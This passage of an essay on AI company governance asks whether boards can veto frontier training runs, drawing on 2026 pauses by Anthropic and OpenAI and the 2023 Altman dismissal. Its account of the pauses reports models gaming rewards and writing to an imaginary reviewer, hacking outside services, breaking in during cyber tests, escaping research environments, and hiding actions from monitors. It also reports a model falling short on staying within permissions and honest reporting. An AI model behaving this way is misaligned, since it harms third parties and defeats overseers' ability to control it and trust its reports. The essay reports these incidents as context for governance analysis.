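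In these situations, the developer has a clear lead or its rival is also being careful, so it loses least by waiting. The policy does not require a delay in the case that worries most people, a close race against a careless competitor. Suppose M can automate AI research and a rival with weak safeguards is three months behind. Anthropic's rules would not require M's developer to wait, because it has no secure lead and its competitor has no strong safety argument.

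Anthropic may also seldom have strong evidence about all its competitors, because companies keep their unreleased models secret. Karnofsky described these commitments mainly as a signal of intentions, with limited benefits and drawbacks. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations too, and would "strongly consider" doing so, but this leaves the choice to the company.

OpenAI's framework keeps its requirements in force unless a competitor has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so they continue if there is no evidence about competitors. At Anthropic, the duty to delay never begins without evidence about competitors. A board that wants its refusals to hold despite competition would do better with OpenAI's approach, provided that directors decide whether the conditions for relaxing a requirement have been met.

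### The pauses of 2026

Within months of Anthropic's change, both companies had stopped important work without a law that forced them to.

| What stopped | When and for how long | Who is reported to have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's changes to its RL environments | About a month from April | No person or body named |
| OpenAI's RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | No person or body named |
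| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Until 28 August; start of the hold not public | No person or body named |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | No person or body named |
| OpenAI's RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | No person or body named |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; announced on 28 September | The company; its head of safety systems explained why |
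| Anthropic's pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, announced on 30 November | Dario Amodei announced it |

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services during the attack, which the company did not name. Smaller training runs and tests continued during the pause, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its more secure environments first. This weakens Anthropic's argument that a developer that pauses loses its ability to do safety research, at least for a short pause that covers only the riskiest training.

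The hold on the largest run probably cost more, but OpenAI gave no figures, mentioning only "great cost and delays to frontier research". If the hold began on 20 July, when the company linked its agents to the attack, it lasted less than six weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September and had delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

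Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had learned to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. The model had also begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the reinforcement learning environments. In April the company froze changes to these environments because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use and returned those to use only after repairing them.

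That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its earlier work. This may have lost Anthropic more business than a brief halt in training would have, since customers notice missing features.

After cybersecurity tests by outside organisations led to break-ins by Claude models, Anthropic paused those tests, briefly paused its own, and stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk environments. It told Axios that it needed time to install live monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most of the RL training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review. Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic was the second leading company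 to reveal such a pause. OpenAI had disclosed its own less than two weeks earlier, so for part of the summer both companies were holding back work without the public knowing.

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model got limited internet access through a configuration error. The company then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and ways to reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training on 1 October. It announced this only on 23 October, a day after METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said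 it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of a company giving up something customers would have wanted. The model wrote better than the one OpenAI was already selling and was less likely to give up on hard tasks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its permissions and telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI still gave up fairly little. Customers could keep using the earlier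 Astra, and OpenAI hopes to build future models from the same base model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*.

These cases disprove the strongest version of the competition argument, that no company can ever stop alone. But they fit the weaker version well, because the pauses were short or covered only part of the work, and several followed accidents that had already exposed the companies to lawsuits, lost trust and attacks on their own systems. No company has yet held back a finished model for a year while a competitor sold a similar one.

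Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, which the company can do by itself, and pacing across the industry, which needs coordination with competitors and governments. It wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for industry-wide pacing. Making such a mechanism lawful is difficult because American competition law can prohibit rivals from agreeing to delay their products. A board can refuse a step on its own, but arranging a joint delay with a competitor's board would be legally risky.

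### Managers' decisions and directors' decisions

None of the companies' announcements about these pauses mentions a decision by directors. OpenAI's posts use "we" without identifying who ordered the halts or approved the restarts. Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but may not have made it, and the Safety and Security Committee may have played a part. Anthropic says that its security team directed the April security work, which took priority over research where necessary. This is the clearest case at either company of a named group redirecting other people's work, and that group was part of management.

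The only public evidence of directors delaying anything is Zico Kolter's testimony about two formal requests to delay models. Directors may also have pressed for the pauses in private, or managers may have stopped because they expected directors to object. The public record doesn't show whether either of these happened or managers made the decision entirely by themselves.

This gap limits what the pauses can show about a board veto. When managers choose to stop, they have already accepted the consequences and will explain the decision to staff. A veto is only needed when managers want to continue, and nobody has publicly described a case in 2026 in which directors stopped a training run against management's wishes. OpenAI's managers may have had excellent evidence for the restarts on 28 August and 1 October, but outsiders don't know whether anyone with the power to refuse examined it.

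### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best-known attempt by an AI company's directors to enforce a decision against its managers took place at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit's board controlled the company, and neither investors nor employees had a vote on who led it. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair and resigned from the company that day.

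The directors gave almost no further explanation. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board, learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to bring Altman back. On Monday Microsoft offered to hire him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too.

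Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever left the board and only Adam D'Angelo stayed. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and a law firm's review later found that they had acted within their discretion. The dismissal did not hold because the company had little value without its staff, and another company was ready to employ nearly all of them.

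Employees had a financial reason to oppose Altman's dismissal. They had been preparing to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many also trusted Altman, and the board had given them little reason to change their minds. The letter doesn't show how many people signed for money, out of loyalty or because their colleagues had signed.

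Delaying a training run is a much milder step than dismissing a chief executive. If directors held back M's run for six weeks because its test environment had an open network connection, they could explain the fault to staff and say what would end the delay. Few people would leave a well-paid job over that. Microsoft's offer also attracted employees because they could follow a leader they knew. A delay leaves the leader in place, so staff have much less reason to leave together.

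But a veto's strength depends on what happens if managers ignore it. The directors' last resort is to dismiss the chief executive, and when OpenAI's board did this in 2023, he was reinstated within days. A board therefore needs other ways to enforce a refusal. Software could withhold the chips or passwords for a run until the approval is on record. At OpenAI, the 2025 agreement, which the directors did not have in 2023, also gives California's attorney general a possible role if the company disregards the committee's powers.

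### What a stock market listing would change

Anthropic's planned sale of shares would make the financial cost of a refusal visible every day. If a six-week delay to M cut the value of a trillion-dollar company by 5 percent, shareholders would lose $50 billion on paper, long before anyone knew whether the delay had prevented an accident. Executives and employees who hold shares would lose money too, which could make them less patient with directors, even if they agreed with them about the risk.

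Outside shareholders would find it hard to remove those directors, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders would control the elections. Investors could put more pressure on the company by selling their shares than by voting, since a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money for chips.

A lawsuit would be a weaker threat, because Delaware's lenient standard for directors of public benefit corporations would probably protect a committee that delayed M's run after reading the evidence.

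Listing on a stock exchange could make a board's refusals more credible in one respect. Securities law penalises companies that mislead investors about important facts, so a company that told the market it required board approval for frontier training runs would take a legal risk if it ignored that requirement. Its lawyers might respond by removing firm promises from public documents, as companies often do when a promise could lead to a lawsuit. A board that wants its veto to survive a listing should therefore have the company put it in the charter or bylaws before it sells shares, when investors can factor it into the price they pay.

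The effect on employees could go either way. In 2023 OpenAI's staff depended on one planned share sale, which the board's decision threatened. Employees of a listed company can sell their shares on the market once any initial restrictions end, so they would have less reason to fight a single decision, but also less reason to stay afterwards.

The period just before a listing may be the hardest time for a board to refuse approval, because a delay could reduce the price of the whole offering. Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model five weeks after the company filed its registration statement, which suggests that a planned listing does not rule out a pause. But Amodei is the chief executive, and directors would find it much harder to impose the same delay against his wishes.
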